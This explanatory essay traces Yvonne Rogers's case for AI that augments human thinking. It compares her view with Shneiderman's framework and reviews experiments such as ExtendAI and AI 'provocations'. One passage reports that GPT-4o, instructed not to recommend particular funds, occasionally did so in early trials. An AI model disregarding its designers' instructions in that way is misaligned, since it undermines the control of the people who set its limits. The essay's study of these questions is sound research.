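# Yvonne Rogers's argument for human-centred AI that augments people instead of replacing them

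## Two earlier arguments about how much computers should do for people

Yvonne Rogers, professor of interaction design at University College London (UCL), argues that designers should build artificial intelligence (AI) to extend what people can think, create and do, not to take over their tasks. She made this argument in a short commentary in 2022 and has since developed it in lectures and experiments. In *Supercharging the Human Mind With AI* (2024), the abstract of a lecture at Cambridge, she listed some of the roles she has in mind for such AI: suggesting, prompting, counter-arguing, nudging and acting as a sparring partner.

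Rogers works in human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. She trained in psychology and ergonomics, then taught at Sussex University. The Collège de France's *Yvonne Rogers* lists her later posts at Indiana University (2003 to 2006), the Open University (until 2011) and UCL (since 2011). She directs UCL's Interaction Centre. The Royal Society's *Professor Yvonne Rogers FRS* credits her with work on "external cognition", a theory of how people use things outside their heads, such as diagrams, to think. It also credits her with work on "in the wild" studies, which test technology where people live and work instead of in a laboratory. The society gave her its Milner Award for computer science in 2022.

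HCI began with the fairly narrow aim of making computers easy and efficient for a single user. By the late 2000s, most people used computers without much trouble. In *The Changing Face of Human-Computer Interaction in the Age of Ubiquitous Computing*, Rogers (2009) argued that the field had more pressing things to study. Many drivers had replaced map reading with satellite navigation, and people stored numbers and addresses in their phones instead of remembering them. She wanted HCI researchers to ask how such devices affect people's minds and social lives, and to design technology that augments everyday activities.

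Augmentation means using a machine to help a person do a task better or differently while the person goes on doing it. Automation means having a machine do a task, or part of one, that a person used to do. Someone who wants a chart in a spreadsheet can tell an AI assistant to make it, which is automation, or can make it with an assistant that explains each step, which is augmentation. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025) tested both kinds of assistant with 20 people. Eighteen felt more in control with the step-by-step assistant in a spreadsheet, and 16 did in the design program Figma. Eleven found full automation a gamble. These figures measure how much control people felt they had, not how good their charts were.

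A single device can do part of a task for people and also help them engage with their surroundings. In a lecture at Oxford, Rogers (2022) described a study in which she and a master's student sent 28 people along an unfamiliar route through London. One group used a paper map and the other used a map on a phone. The phone does part of the navigating, since the walker follows a moving dot and no longer has to match the streets to the map. A week later, the phone group recognised more views of the streets they had walked through. The paper group drew sketch maps that included more of the crossroads and showed the layout more accurately. Rogers's interpretation was that the phone users had more time to look around and enjoy the walk but formed a poorer mental map. She called this an initial study and admitted that good experimental controls are hard to achieve on a city street.

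### Calm computing and Rogers's reply to it

Rogers first argued for augmentation in a debate about ubiquitous computing, the spread of computers from the desk into rooms, clothes and household objects. Mark Weiser, a scientist at Xerox's research centre in California, had set the field's direction. His paper *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) began with the claim that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". His model was writing, which is on street signs and sweet wrappers but which hardly anyone now thinks of as a technology. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, Weiser and Brown (1996) named this approach "calm technology". A calm technology stays at the edge of a person's attention, moves to the centre when needed and then returns to the edge. They wrote that comfortable shoes and a fine pen already work somewhat like this, while pagers, email and television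 bombard people.

Rogers (2006), in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, revisited the story Weiser had used to illustrate his idea, about a day in the life of Sal, an executive and single mother. Sal's alarm clock detects her tossing about before she wakes and asks whether she wants coffee. Her windows display the trails of neighbours who passed by early that morning. When she meets a traffic jam or cannot park, unseen computers tell her where to go. Rogers compared Sal to the landed aristocracy of Victorian England, whose servants did everything for them and stayed invisible.

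Researchers had spent some fifteen years trying to build parts of this world, and Rogers found the results disappointing. One approach, context-aware computing, uses sensors to detect where people are and what they are doing, so that a device can offer them something relevant. An early system called comMotion gave drivers and cyclists a spoken reminder when they passed a shop that sold groceries they needed. Rogers accepted that such simple reminders were possible. Anything more ambitious needs a model of what a person wants at a given moment, and the available models were based on the assumption that people behave rationally and predictably. Field studies of people with Alzheimer's disease and of high-powered professionals had shown that daily life is far more fluid and idiosyncratic than this. She expected context-aware systems to succeed only in highly constrained settings.

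Researchers in ambient intelligence wanted to build rooms and appliances that would predict people's needs and act on them. IBM's BlueEyes project aimed to build computers that could "see" and "feel" as humans do. Its website listed among its achievements a television that turned itself on when somebody made eye contact with it. Rogers imagined such a television coming on when someone reading a book looked up and stared into space for a moment. She expected machines to misread people more often than other people do, and people to be less forgiving of machines' mistakes.

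Another reason monitoring systems troubled her was how much they could reveal. In one residential care home, researchers had put badges on residents and staff, switches on the doors and load sensors in the beds. The load sensors were meant to track changes in weight, but they could also show how well a resident slept, and a sudden large increase could mean that somebody else had got into the bed.

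She also asked whether anyone should want Sal's life even if engineers could deliver it. "Will our abilities to learn, remember and think for ourselves suffer", she wrote, if people rely on their surroundings to do these things for them? She offered no data on this, but it is still the more durable half of her case. Her complaint that machines cannot read people well enough was a judgement on the technology of 2006, and it loses force with every improvement. The worry about lost abilities grows as the technology improves, because people hand more over to a machine that works.

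Weiser was a less obvious target than the paper's title suggests. Weiser (1996), in *Open House*, recalled an argument on stage with Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab, who looked forward to "intelligent agents" that would answer people's every need. An actor dressed as a butler illustrated these agents, and Weiser found him distracting and intrusive. The idea of computers that take the initiative owes at least as much to later work on "proactive computing", which Rogers also criticised, as it does to Weiser. But Rogers's reading of Weiser has a basis in his own text, where Sal's alarm clock offers coffee unasked.

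Rogers instead proposed a shift "from proactive computing to proactive people". She wanted designers to build technology that draws people further into what they are doing, and sometimes excites or provokes them, whereas Weiser had wanted technology that people use without thinking about it. She also wanted designers to put together small sets of tools for a particular place and purpose instead of trying to make whole environments smart. She compared this with the history of AI, where attempts to build a real mind had failed and programs for specific problems had revived the field.

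One of her examples is Ambient Wood, a project she had worked on. Children explored a wood with handmade devices for listening, viewing and recording. As they moved about, some of the devices played the sounds of biological processes or showed images of organisms and video clips of life cycles. The children gathered other material deliberately, and the system combined some of it into pictures of where and how they had explored. The technology let them see and hear processes that nobody can perceive just by walking through a wood, but they still had to decide where to go and how to interpret what they found.

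Ambient Wood used sensors, like the care home, so Rogers cannot have objected to sensing itself. She made this clearest when discussing WaterBot, a device for the household tap that plays chimes and encouraging messages when someone turns the water off. The people whose behaviour WaterBot records also receive the information, interpret it and decide what to do about it, whereas in the care home staff and relatives did this.

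The evidence for the new programme was thin. Rogers reported that evaluations of projects like Ambient Wood had found better understanding and an "immense sense of engagement", but many of the projects had required a lot of equipment, money and researchers' time. She also asked why anyone should go to such lengths when children can be highly creative with a cardboard box, and answered that digital and physical toys provoke different kinds of learning. That may be true, but it does not show that the learning from digital toys is worth the extra expense.

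### Shneiderman's two axes

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and one of the founders of HCI, reached a related position through another dispute with the MIT Media Lab. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalled several public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes, a professor at the lab. Maes wanted software agents that act without being asked, based on a user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users understand and control. His later work helped establish the term human-centred AI (HCAI) for the view that designers should build AI around human needs and use it to strengthen human abilities.

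Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticised a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help and the person makes every decision. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. The six levels that American engineers use to classify self-driving cars have the same form, and Shneiderman admitted that his own publications had repeated the idea. Sheridan had remarked in 2000 that people took the levels more seriously than he expected.

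Shneiderman's proposal was to measure automation and human control separately. A device can then be high on both, low on both, or high on only one, and his paper has examples of each:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle | Digital camera |
| Low human control | Mousetrap | Airbag |

The corner with high levels of both human control and automation is usually the one to aim for. A phone camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for a shaking hand, while the photographer frames the picture, chooses the moment and can touch the screen to correct the focus. The other corners suit some devices. An airbag must open before anybody could decide to open it. People ride bicycles partly because they enjoy using a skill, and more automation could spoil that pleasure.

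Shneiderman applied the idea to pain relief in hospital. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump varies the dose according to the time of day and readings from body sensors, but no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. A third design gives the patient a trigger, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses and a cap on the total. The design he preferred keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, explains to the patient why there is a limit, and reports to a control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps. This last pump has no clear place on the old scale, because the patient and the machine both do more than they did with the drip.

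How much control counts as high is less clear. Shneiderman also put the lift (elevator) in the corner with the camera, although a passenger only chooses a floor. He justified this by pointing to the feedback from the lit button and the progress display, and to firefighters' ability to override the system. If choosing the goal and watching the progress are enough, quite autonomous machines could count as under human control. He conceded that the field lacked objective measures of control and autonomy and called for research to develop them. The framework is still in use. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the subject, presents the two axes as a way to reason about failures from too much automation and from too much human control.

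Shneiderman wanted the framework to produce systems that are reliable, safe and trustworthy, and he linked each quality to a different group of people. Engineers make a system reliable by testing it and keeping records that let them trace failures. Managers make it safe by inviting staff to report problems and reviewing near misses. Trustworthiness depends on outsiders such as regulators, auditors and insurers. He preferred "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it.

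Shneiderman first cited accidents to argue against autonomy as a design goal. Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War. In the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic flight-control system, MCAS, relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed. Shneiderman also drew on earlier critics who had found that people work harder, and often perform worse, when they must supervise a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict.

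The accidents are good evidence against hiding automation from the people who depend on it, but weaker evidence against autonomy in general, because a list of failures does not show how often people would have failed at the same tasks. Shneiderman recognized that human control can also be deadly. He recommended devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars and controls that stop train drivers from taking curves too fast, and he expected cars to need less control from drivers as safety features improved.

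His other reasons do not depend on accident rates. In the essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he argued that people remain responsible for what their machines do, and so must be able to anticipate it. He also thought that some kinds of help diminish the person who receives them. His example was a home robot that clears an older person's table and carries the plates to the dishwasher. He would rather build a small dishwasher into the table, so that the person can slide the plates in without help. The 2020 paper said less about what happens to people's skills over the years. It said that difficult questions remained about the loss of skills that people need when automation fails, and about how to stay alert with little to do.

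## The 2022 commentary and how it differs from Shneiderman's framework

Rogers set out her case for human-centred AI in a two-page reply to *Avoiding adverse autonomous agent actions*, an article by Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida. The journal *Human–Computer Interaction* published the article online in November 2021. It opened the printed issue of May 2022, followed by a series of short replies that included Rogers's.

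### Hancock's warning and the other replies

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a task and acts without a person directing each step. Hancock expected such systems to develop until they were truly independent of people. Kieslich (2021), in *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions*, summarised Hancock's article as a forecast of great promise and serious, even existential, threats. Hancock concluded that humanity should prepare for harmful actions by these agents and suggested ways to do so.

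Hancock accepted that existing machines are autonomous only some of the time. He called these periods "isles of autonomy", since people manage and control the machines the rest of the time. In *The Intentions of Washing Machines*, Harper thought Hancock reasoned from these machines to independent ones by claiming that a machine that learns will eventually become self-aware, and that self-awareness will make it like us.

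Harper, a researcher at Lancaster University, could not see why learning should lead to awareness. He knew of no research in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, showing that it does, and Hancock cited none. He argued that people call themselves self-aware when they know their own intentions, can answer for them and can sometimes disown them. A self-aware washing machine would therefore have to be able to refuse to do the washing, perhaps because it preferred to be a search engine. Harper knew that this sounded fatuous, but he wanted to show how little thought had gone into the words "like us".

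Harper also argued that earlier AI failed because it aimed at general intelligence, and that recent AI succeeds because each system sticks to a particular task. He thought search engines were good because they only search. Rogers had drawn a similar lesson from the same history in 2006, when she recommended small sets of tools for particular purposes. Harper's argument is much less convincing now that a single generative AI system, which produces text, images, code or other content on request, can do many jobs that its builders never specified.

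His point about self-awareness has held up better, because doing more tasks is not evidence of being aware. But it addresses only part of the warning, since a machine can cause great harm without awareness, as the flight-control system of the Boeing 737 MAX did.

Other contributors questioned different parts of the article. Kieslich, a social scientist, agreed that the growth of AI was unstoppable. He left aside whether machines would surpass human intelligence and focused on how public opinion affects the adoption of autonomous agents. People who see mainly the benefits may expect too much, and people who see mainly the threats may fear more than the facts justify. Selmer Bringsjord declared in the title of his reply that without the precision of logic, Hancock's hope of avoiding harm was "just wishful thinking". Carroll (2022), in *Should humans look forward to autonomous others?*, asked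 whether people should welcome such machines at all.

Any human-centred approach seems to assume that people belong at the centre of events. Hancock later doubted that this was a given, especially as autonomous systems develop. In the abstract of a 2023 essay, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) published in *Past President Pens "Are Humans Still Necessary?"*, he called the habit of placing people there an "anthropocentric fable". A designer can agree with him and still want machines that serve people.

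### What Rogers proposed

Rogers called human-centred AI "the new zeitgeist" in the title of her reply. She had already given a conference talk called *The New Zeitgeist* in November 2020. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, quotes three phrases from the second page of the commentary. The first describes the goal as "designing AI systems that enhance human capacities and improve their experiences", as opposed to replacing people through automation. The other two are "reimagining human-machine interaction in all its guises" and "the creeping creepiness of AI".

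The first phrase contains two aims that can conflict. Rogers interprets her map study as showing that the phone gave people a more enjoyable walk but a poorer mental map. A designer who wants both results can't tell from the phrase how to decide which matters more in a given case.

Guest also quotes a definition that IBM researchers published in the same year. Like Rogers, they want AI that augments human abilities and does not displace them, but they add that it should preserve human control, work transparently, produce fair outcomes and respect privacy. Rogers's statement of the goal does not include these safeguards.

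Her lecture at Oxford on 22 February 2022 gives some idea of what she meant by reimagining interaction. Rogers divided her subject into extending the body and extending the mind, and many of her examples had no screen or keyboard. In one project, run with the philosopher Andy Clark and others, blindfolded people wore an array of small vibrating motors on their stomachs. A camera above a table tracked a rolling ball and the wearer's hand, and a computer turned both positions into patterns of vibration. The wearer tried to catch the ball by bringing the two vibrations together. Her team took the equipment to schools and science museums, where thousands of people tried it, and she was struck by how quickly they learned.

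Another project put lights on the handle of a supermarket trolley. More lights came on, for example, the further a product had travelled. The handle found and compared the information, while the shopper still decided what to buy. Both devices give people information they would otherwise lack, rather than doing a job for them.

Augmentation can have drawbacks too. Rogers showed a news clip about a robotic extra thumb that the wearer controls with the big toes. People used it to peel a banana and to hold a cup while the fingers of the same hand stirred in milk. According to the clip, prolonged use might leave the brain less certain about how the hand works. So a device designed to augment people may still disturb an ability they already have.

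The phrase alone does not make clear what Rogers found creepy about AI. Her 2006 example of a bed sensor that could reveal a second person in the bed would fit. At the end of the Oxford lecture, she said she also worried that people might lose the ability to think for themselves, a concern she had already raised in 2006, and that they might trust technology too much and miss its errors.

### Whether a design goal answers Hancock

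Hancock asked how people could avoid harm from machines that had become independent of them. Rogers replied with a goal for designers. How well that goal addresses Hancock's concern depends partly on how such machines would arise.

If Hancock is right that learning leads to self-awareness, the goal of augmenting people gives little protection. An AI sparring partner that learns from its user would be on the same path as a machine built to replace the user, whatever its designer intended. Rogers's reply therefore needs a claim like Harper's, that machines do not become independent merely by learning. If that is so, autonomous agents exist because people decide to build them, and a better idea of what AI is for could change some of those decisions.

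An agent that completes a whole job without supervision is worth a great deal to a company that would otherwise pay somebody to do it. A company that wants such an agent has no reason to adopt Rogers's goal of augmenting people instead of replacing them. Designers of thinking tools can decline to build these agents, but they cannot stop others from building them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) address builders directly in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that the risks to people rise as users cede more control to an agent, and become severe when no human constraints remain. This isn't true of every machine, since an airbag gives the passenger no control and makes the passenger safer. It is more plausible for agents that can take many kinds of action in situations their builders did not foresee. Their proposal also has no force until a government or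 a company adopts it, but an inspector could more easily check whether a system acts without human constraints than whether it enhances human capacities.

Shneiderman offers more than Rogers does on how to govern AI. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he called it dangerous to start from machine autonomy when designing technology, and gave stock-market flash crashes as an early consequence. On his web page on human-centred AI, he summarised fifteen recommendations for governing the technology, including independent audits by accounting firms, insurers who pay for failures, and voluntary standards from professional bodies, alongside government regulation. These measures put pressure on a company even if it doesn't share his view of what AI is for. They work less well on developers who need no insurance, sell no product or operate beyond regulators' reach.

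Rogers was writing two pages for a journal of interface research, so it was reasonable to offer readers a design goal. As an answer to Hancock, that goal addresses the harm designers would do by pursuing the wrong aim, but not the harm other people would do by deliberately pursuing autonomy.

### Control and expanded thinking

Shneiderman and Rogers want much the same future. In April 2022 Shneiderman described human-centred AI as technology that would "augment, amplify, empower, and enhance humans rather than replace them". He hoped it would help people see, think, create and act in extraordinary ways. Both use the word "supertool" for AI that greatly extends a person's abilities.

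Shneiderman and the 2022 commentary use the term "supertool" to stress different things. Shneiderman lists supertools among his metaphors for good design, along with active appliances, remotely operated devices and information-rich displays, as an alternative to machines that imitate people. He argues that researchers who want to understand intelligence may have good reason to emulate human behaviour, but that designers are wrong to carry that aim into products. A supertool does remarkable things but, like the tools people have always built, leaves its user in charge and responsible for the result.

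In the abstract of her 2024 Cambridge lecture, Rogers called for supertools that do more than make tasks efficient. They should "expand our minds, daring us to think differently", and help people overcome obstacles to creative leaps. Rogers is more concerned with how a supertool affects its user's mind than with who controls it, which is Shneiderman's main concern.

Rogers described her vision as "more radical" than the movement towards responsible AI, by which she meant AI that is reliable, competent and trustworthy. The abstract does not name Shneiderman, but he called for AI that is reliable, safe and trustworthy. If she had him in mind, the contrast is a little unfair, because he also wants technology to support creativity. They differ more clearly in what each has worked out in detail.

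Shneiderman has a detailed account of how people can control AI. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022), he grouped AI with earlier powerful technologies that people had to learn to control, such as fire, horse-drawn wagons and steam engines. His 2022 book, according to a *Book Review* from HFES, argues that automated systems should be comprehensible, predictable and controllable. It recommends control centres, where people watch over automated operations, and audit trails, which let them trace the steps that led to an error. Rogers has no comparable account of what should happen when a system fails. She says more than Shneiderman about how an AI might take part in someone's thinking, for instance by arguing against them.

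A system can satisfy Shneiderman's requirements and still do little for Rogers's aim. An example from her Oxford lecture helps show how. Banks and stock exchanges employ compliance officers to look for market abuse. In spoofing, one kind of abuse, a trader places a very large order to move a price, cancels it, and then trades in the opposite direction at the better price. Software at companies such as Nasdaq issues an alert whenever trading matches a pattern from past abuse. Officers close most alerts as harmless. To investigate the others, they search emails, texts and news reports, and they keep many of the connections in their heads.

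Suppose a bank gave its officers an AI system that read all this material, recommended closing or pursuing each alert, and stated its reasons. An officer could accept or reject each recommendation, an audit trail could record the decision, and a supervisor could reverse it. The system would be highly automated and people would have the final say, the combination Shneiderman usually recommends. Yet an officer who glanced at the reasons and accepted nearly everything would do hardly any detective work, and a new recruit might never learn how to do it.

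The tools Rogers described at Oxford give the officer a different role. A team that had worked at Nasdaq designed a large digital canvas on which officers could lay out evidence side by side. One tool showed who was connected with whom, and another helped officers build a case that colleagues could see. Rogers accepted that AI could take over the slow and error-prone parts of the work, but officers would still look for the connections and decide what they meant.

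The tools were unfinished, and she reported no test of whether officers caught more abuse with them. This matters because a bank that cares only about catching spoofers could reasonably choose the system that recommends a verdict if that system caught more.

Shneiderman could answer that approving recommendations at a glance is a poor kind of control, since he also wants users to understand their systems. But an officer might know exactly how the software ranks alerts and still be unable to investigate one without it. Explanations also don't reliably make people think. Rogers mentioned research in which people relied so heavily on an AI system's explanations that they failed to notice its errors. Explanations added to strengthen users' control may therefore make them less watchful.

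Shneiderman also wants technology to raise people's self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability. That belief is valuable, but it can be mistaken. Someone who produces excellent reports with an AI system may feel more capable while becoming worse at writing them alone.

The two aims can also conflict in the opposite way, when a tool makes people think by taking away a little of their control. Rogers suggested in the same lecture that an agent might interrupt people who are about to click on a link in a fraudulent email and ask whether they are sure. The interruption only works if it comes when they would rather carry on. Her idea of an AI sparring partner also fits poorly with Shneiderman's principle of predictability, because an opponent whose every argument the user can foresee is not much use. A designer could reconcile the two by making it clear when the agent will object, and letting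 the user switch it off, without making what it will say predictable.

These aims also call for different evidence. An evaluator can find out whether people control a system by examining it and watching them try to stop it, correct it or reverse what it has done. To judge whether the system has expanded their thinking, the evaluator has to find out whether they considered possibilities they would otherwise have missed, and what they can still do when they no longer have it.

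## AI that makes people think: the proposal and its tests, 2022 to 2026

Rogers proposed her AI sparring partner on 23 October 2024 in the Wheeler Lecture, the annual distinguished lecture of Cambridge's computer science department. Besides AI that suggests and probes, she mentioned "a form of super-ego", using Freud's term for the part of the mind that judges and restrains the rest.

These roles make different demands on the user. A system that suggests ideas gives the user material to use or ignore. A system that probes asks questions for the user to answer, and a sparring partner objects to the answers. Users who receive plenty of suggestions may stop looking for their own ideas, and those who face constant objections may give up on the tool. The lecture's abstract does not specify which role suits which task, so this needs to be tested in experiments.

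In 2022, Rogers and her colleagues Leon Reicherts and Gun Woo Park had already presented a chatbot that asked people probing questions while they worked through a complex decision, but left all the analysis to them.

### The ExtendAI experiment

A later system also commented on people's reasoning. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Rogers co-wrote, compared it with a system that only gave advice. The researchers built a simulated trading website with 31 exchange-traded funds, each of which holds shares in many companies but trades like a single share. The site's two assistants both used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

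RecommendAI had a button that produced a list of funds to add or remove. ExtendAI had a text box where participants wrote which funds they meant to buy or sell and why. ExtendAI then returned their text with comments in bold about risk, likely returns and overlaps between regions or industries. The researchers instructed the model not to recommend particular funds, but in early trials it occasionally did.

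The researchers wanted people to reason forwards, towards their own solution. Someone given a finished recommendation has to reason backwards, working out why the system might have produced it and whether those reasons are good.

Twenty-one people took part, 18 of whom had invested in such funds before. They invested on behalf of an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years. Everyone started in August 2024 with $10,000 and without AI. They then revised their portfolios in a fictional August 2026 and again in August 2028, with another $10,000 each time. They used one assistant in 2026 and the other in 2028, and the order was random. The researchers made up the later prices and news so nobody could rely on memories of real markets.

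One participant planned to buy only one of two funds, IBB and IXJ, which they described as "biotech-related". They gave ExtendAI this plan and recalled being asked in response why they didn't diversify, since the two funds had different focuses. They called this a good suggestion that they hadn't thought of before. RecommendAI could not have commented on the plan, because it received the current portfolio, fund details and the investor's profile, but not the participant's reasoning.

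It is less clear that the advice was good. Funds in related industries often rise and fall together, so buying both may spread risk less than it seems to. The participant gained something new to consider, which is what Rogers asks of such a tool, but that does not mean the decision was better.

The two assistants compared as follows:

| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
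| Felt confident in their decision | 67% | 86% |
| Were satisfied after seeing the outcome | 67% | 43% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Gained new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Preferred this assistant | 10 people | 11 people |

ExtendAI saved people almost no time. They had spent 18 minutes on the first round without any AI, though they were still learning the website then. With ExtendAI, nearly half the time went on writing out their reasoning. They also looked up details of about 20 of the 31 funds, compared with 13 when they used RecommendAI. This suggests they did more of the investigating themselves, but the design more or less required it, since they needed a plan before they could get comments.

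With RecommendAI, 18 of the 21 participants felt confident in their decisions, but only nine were satisfied once they saw how their portfolios had done two years later. With ExtendAI, 14 felt confident and 14 were satisfied. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people relied too heavily on RecommendAI, or that they did not feel the decisions were their own and blamed the assistant when their portfolios did badly. Both explanations are plausible, but satisfaction after two years is a poor measure of a decision meant to last ten, especially since the researchers had invented the prices.

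The portfolios differed little between the two tools. On average, people held shares in 3.0 more countries after using ExtendAI and 2.3 more after using RecommendAI. ExtendAI evened out holdings slightly more across countries, and RecommendAI slightly more across industries. The paper describes ExtendAI's outcomes as slightly better overall, but the change in the number of countries varied so widely between participants (the standard deviation was 5.9 for ExtendAI and 4.2 for RecommendAI) that the difference of 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

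The researchers called the study exploratory and ran no significance tests. In a group of 21, the ten-point gap in helpfulness amounts to two people. Participants could ask each assistant for help only once, so nobody could answer a comment and get a reply, as they would with a sparring partner. GPT-4o is also an old model now. A stronger one would probably write better comments and make better recommendations, so it is hard to guess which assistant would gain more.

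The study also tried to measure how much each assistant influenced people's decisions. With ExtendAI, 23% of the trades people made were not in their original plan. With RecommendAI, 45% of trades matched a recommendation. These figures can't show which assistant had more influence. The 23% leaves out any planned trade that someone kept because of ExtendAI, and the 45% includes trades that people might have made anyway.

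A more serious gap is that no participant wrote out their reasoning without receiving AI comments on it. Writing down a plan can make people think harder even if no one reads it. One participant said that having to do so stopped them from investing on the basis of "simple feelings". Some of ExtendAI's apparent benefit may therefore come from the writing and not from the AI.

### Three tensions in advising people

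The interviews help explain why participants split almost evenly over which assistant they preferred. Reicherts and colleagues found three tensions, each between two things people want from advice.

People want advice they can act on, but they also want to think for themselves. One participant admitted following RecommendAI's instructions "without thinking too much about it". Another read ExtendAI's comments and didn't know what to do next. More specific advice leaves people less to work out for themselves, although one man thought he had probably reflected more with RecommendAI.

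Advice also has to be new to be useful, yet people tend to ignore it if it doesn't fit what they already think. Some participants, who were trying to profit from the latest news, dismissed comments about long-term diversification as too general. Others noticed mainly the comments that agreed with them. One said he had been looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy, and another worried that such confirmation would make him overconfident. This is a problem for Rogers's AI sparring partner, which is most useful to people who are wrong and resist correction.

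The remaining problem is when the AI should give its advice. RecommendAI often gave advice before people had formed a view, and some felt this took away their chance to think independently. ExtendAI could comment only after people had made a plan, and by then some were attached to their plan. One participant said that useful information seems like "noise" at that stage. People who were still making up their minds got more out of the comments.

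Designers may be able to ease some of these tensions, since advice can be new and still build on what somebody has written. It is harder to see how advice could be specific enough to follow immediately while leaving the person much to work out.

The even split is mildly encouraging for Rogers. In earlier experiments, people recruited online to do simple tasks preferred systems that demanded less effort. In this study, nearly half preferred the more demanding system. But most participants were experienced investors, and the researchers recruited them largely through their own contacts and mailing lists, so they may enjoy this kind of thinking more than most people do.

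Reicherts and colleagues also suggest that ExtendAI helped people so subtly that they often didn't notice, which would explain why fewer people reported new insights from it. A simpler explanation is that it gave them fewer new insights.

### Protecting thought and provoking it

The researchers presented ExtendAI in Yokohama in April 2025 at CHI, the main annual conference on human–computer interaction. Rogers and others also ran a workshop there called Tools for Thought, which brought together 56 researchers and designers. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Glassman and colleagues, 2025), which Rogers co-wrote, summarises the workshop's 34 papers and discussion.

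The workshop treated protecting and augmenting people's thinking as parts of the same job. Protection matters because people learn by doing the writing and research they now hand to AI. One contribution drew on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that reflection begins with doubt. Polished text that agrees with the reader may remove that doubt before reflection starts.

The risk seems greatest for people who know least. In one study, students used AI to help find errors in machine-learning code. Those who already understood the problem asked specific questions and did better, while the others asked vaguer questions and pursued unproductive suggestions from the AI. If this pattern holds generally, a tool that augments experts could leave beginners worse off.

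But handing a routine step to AI may leave someone with more energy for a harder one. Tankelevitch and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should study whole workflows, not just single tasks. For example, a tool that produces ideas quickly can be useful during brainstorming, but people who use it too early may fix on its ideas and stop looking for others.

The workshop's approaches to augmentation had much in common with ExtendAI. Most help people work through the difficulties of a task so that they can solve it themselves. Some do this by challenging the user. One proposed AI co-learner is deliberately "ignorant", presenting conflicting views and pointing out what is uncertain. Others provide structure. One system groups similar examples and leaves people to judge and refine the groups. A tutoring project let students switch between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question".

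The workshop did not settle how much difficulty is good for people. Too much drives them away, and too much structure can do the thinking for them. Difficulty is a particular problem at work, where people usually want to finish the job, so designers of a tool that slows them down have to show that the extra effort is worthwhile. Tankelevitch and colleagues also asked whether reflection has to be difficult at all. They concluded that progress in automation should not distract researchers from protecting thought or from finding new ways to augment it. This conclusion sets a research agenda but gives little indication of which of these designs work.

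Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested a design closer to a sparring partner. They were not part of Rogers's group, but Advait Sarkar also has a UCL affiliation and helped run the workshop with her. Their 24 participants used AI to shortlist entries in a spreadsheet, either charities applying for grants or bad films for a family film night. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the entries. For half the participants, each criterion came with a "provocation", a short criticism of it. One provocation was that a criterion meant to favour children's charities might exclude grants that help children indirectly.

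People who saw provocations produced more varied shortlists, but the differences were not statistically significant. The median overlap between two people's charity lists was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). For films it was 0.55 and 0.77. The group with provocations scored slightly lower overall on two questionnaires about reflective thinking, but those differences were not significant either.

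Contrary to what the researchers had hoped, people who saw provocations were less likely to agree that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong. They averaged 3.1 out of 5, significantly lower than the other group's 4.1. The two questionnaires had 30 questions in total, so chance alone could produce one or two significant differences. But the provocation group also rated the system significantly higher for providing security. Perhaps people who see an AI system criticise its own suggestions assume that somebody has already checked them.

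The case for provocations therefore depends on what people said as they worked. After reading a provocation, one participant decided that box-office takings measured a film's popularity more than its quality. Another saw that a criterion was too narrow and needed more keywords. Both are examples of critical thinking, but Drosos and colleagues selected comments of a kind that appeared only in the group with provocations. The comments are therefore better evidence that provocations can prompt such thoughts than that they make people think more critically overall. Some participants also expected to ignore provocations when they were in a hurry, as they do cookie notices.

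This kind of AI may be at a disadvantage in investing and shortlisting because both are decisions. In *Material for Thought*, a paper for the follow-up workshop, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) cite Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination did worse on tasks that involved choosing between options and better on tasks that involved creating something, though only about a tenth of the comparisons were of the second kind.

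That pattern is more consistent with Rogers's hope that AI will help people make creative leaps than with the use of AI for investment advice. It also reveals another gap in the ExtendAI study, which did not include a portfolio chosen by AI alone. Andersson and Elmqvist cite that study as evidence that extending people's reasoning leads to "higher-quality outcomes", but the small differences in diversification it found do not support so strong a claim.

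### What students can do without the AI

None of these experiments tested what people could do once they no longer had the AI, which is what Rogers worried about in 2006. Education researchers test this more often. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on generative AI in education for Stanford University in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their database met their standard for showing cause and effect. Most of the research on students took place in universities, although the review is mainly for schools.

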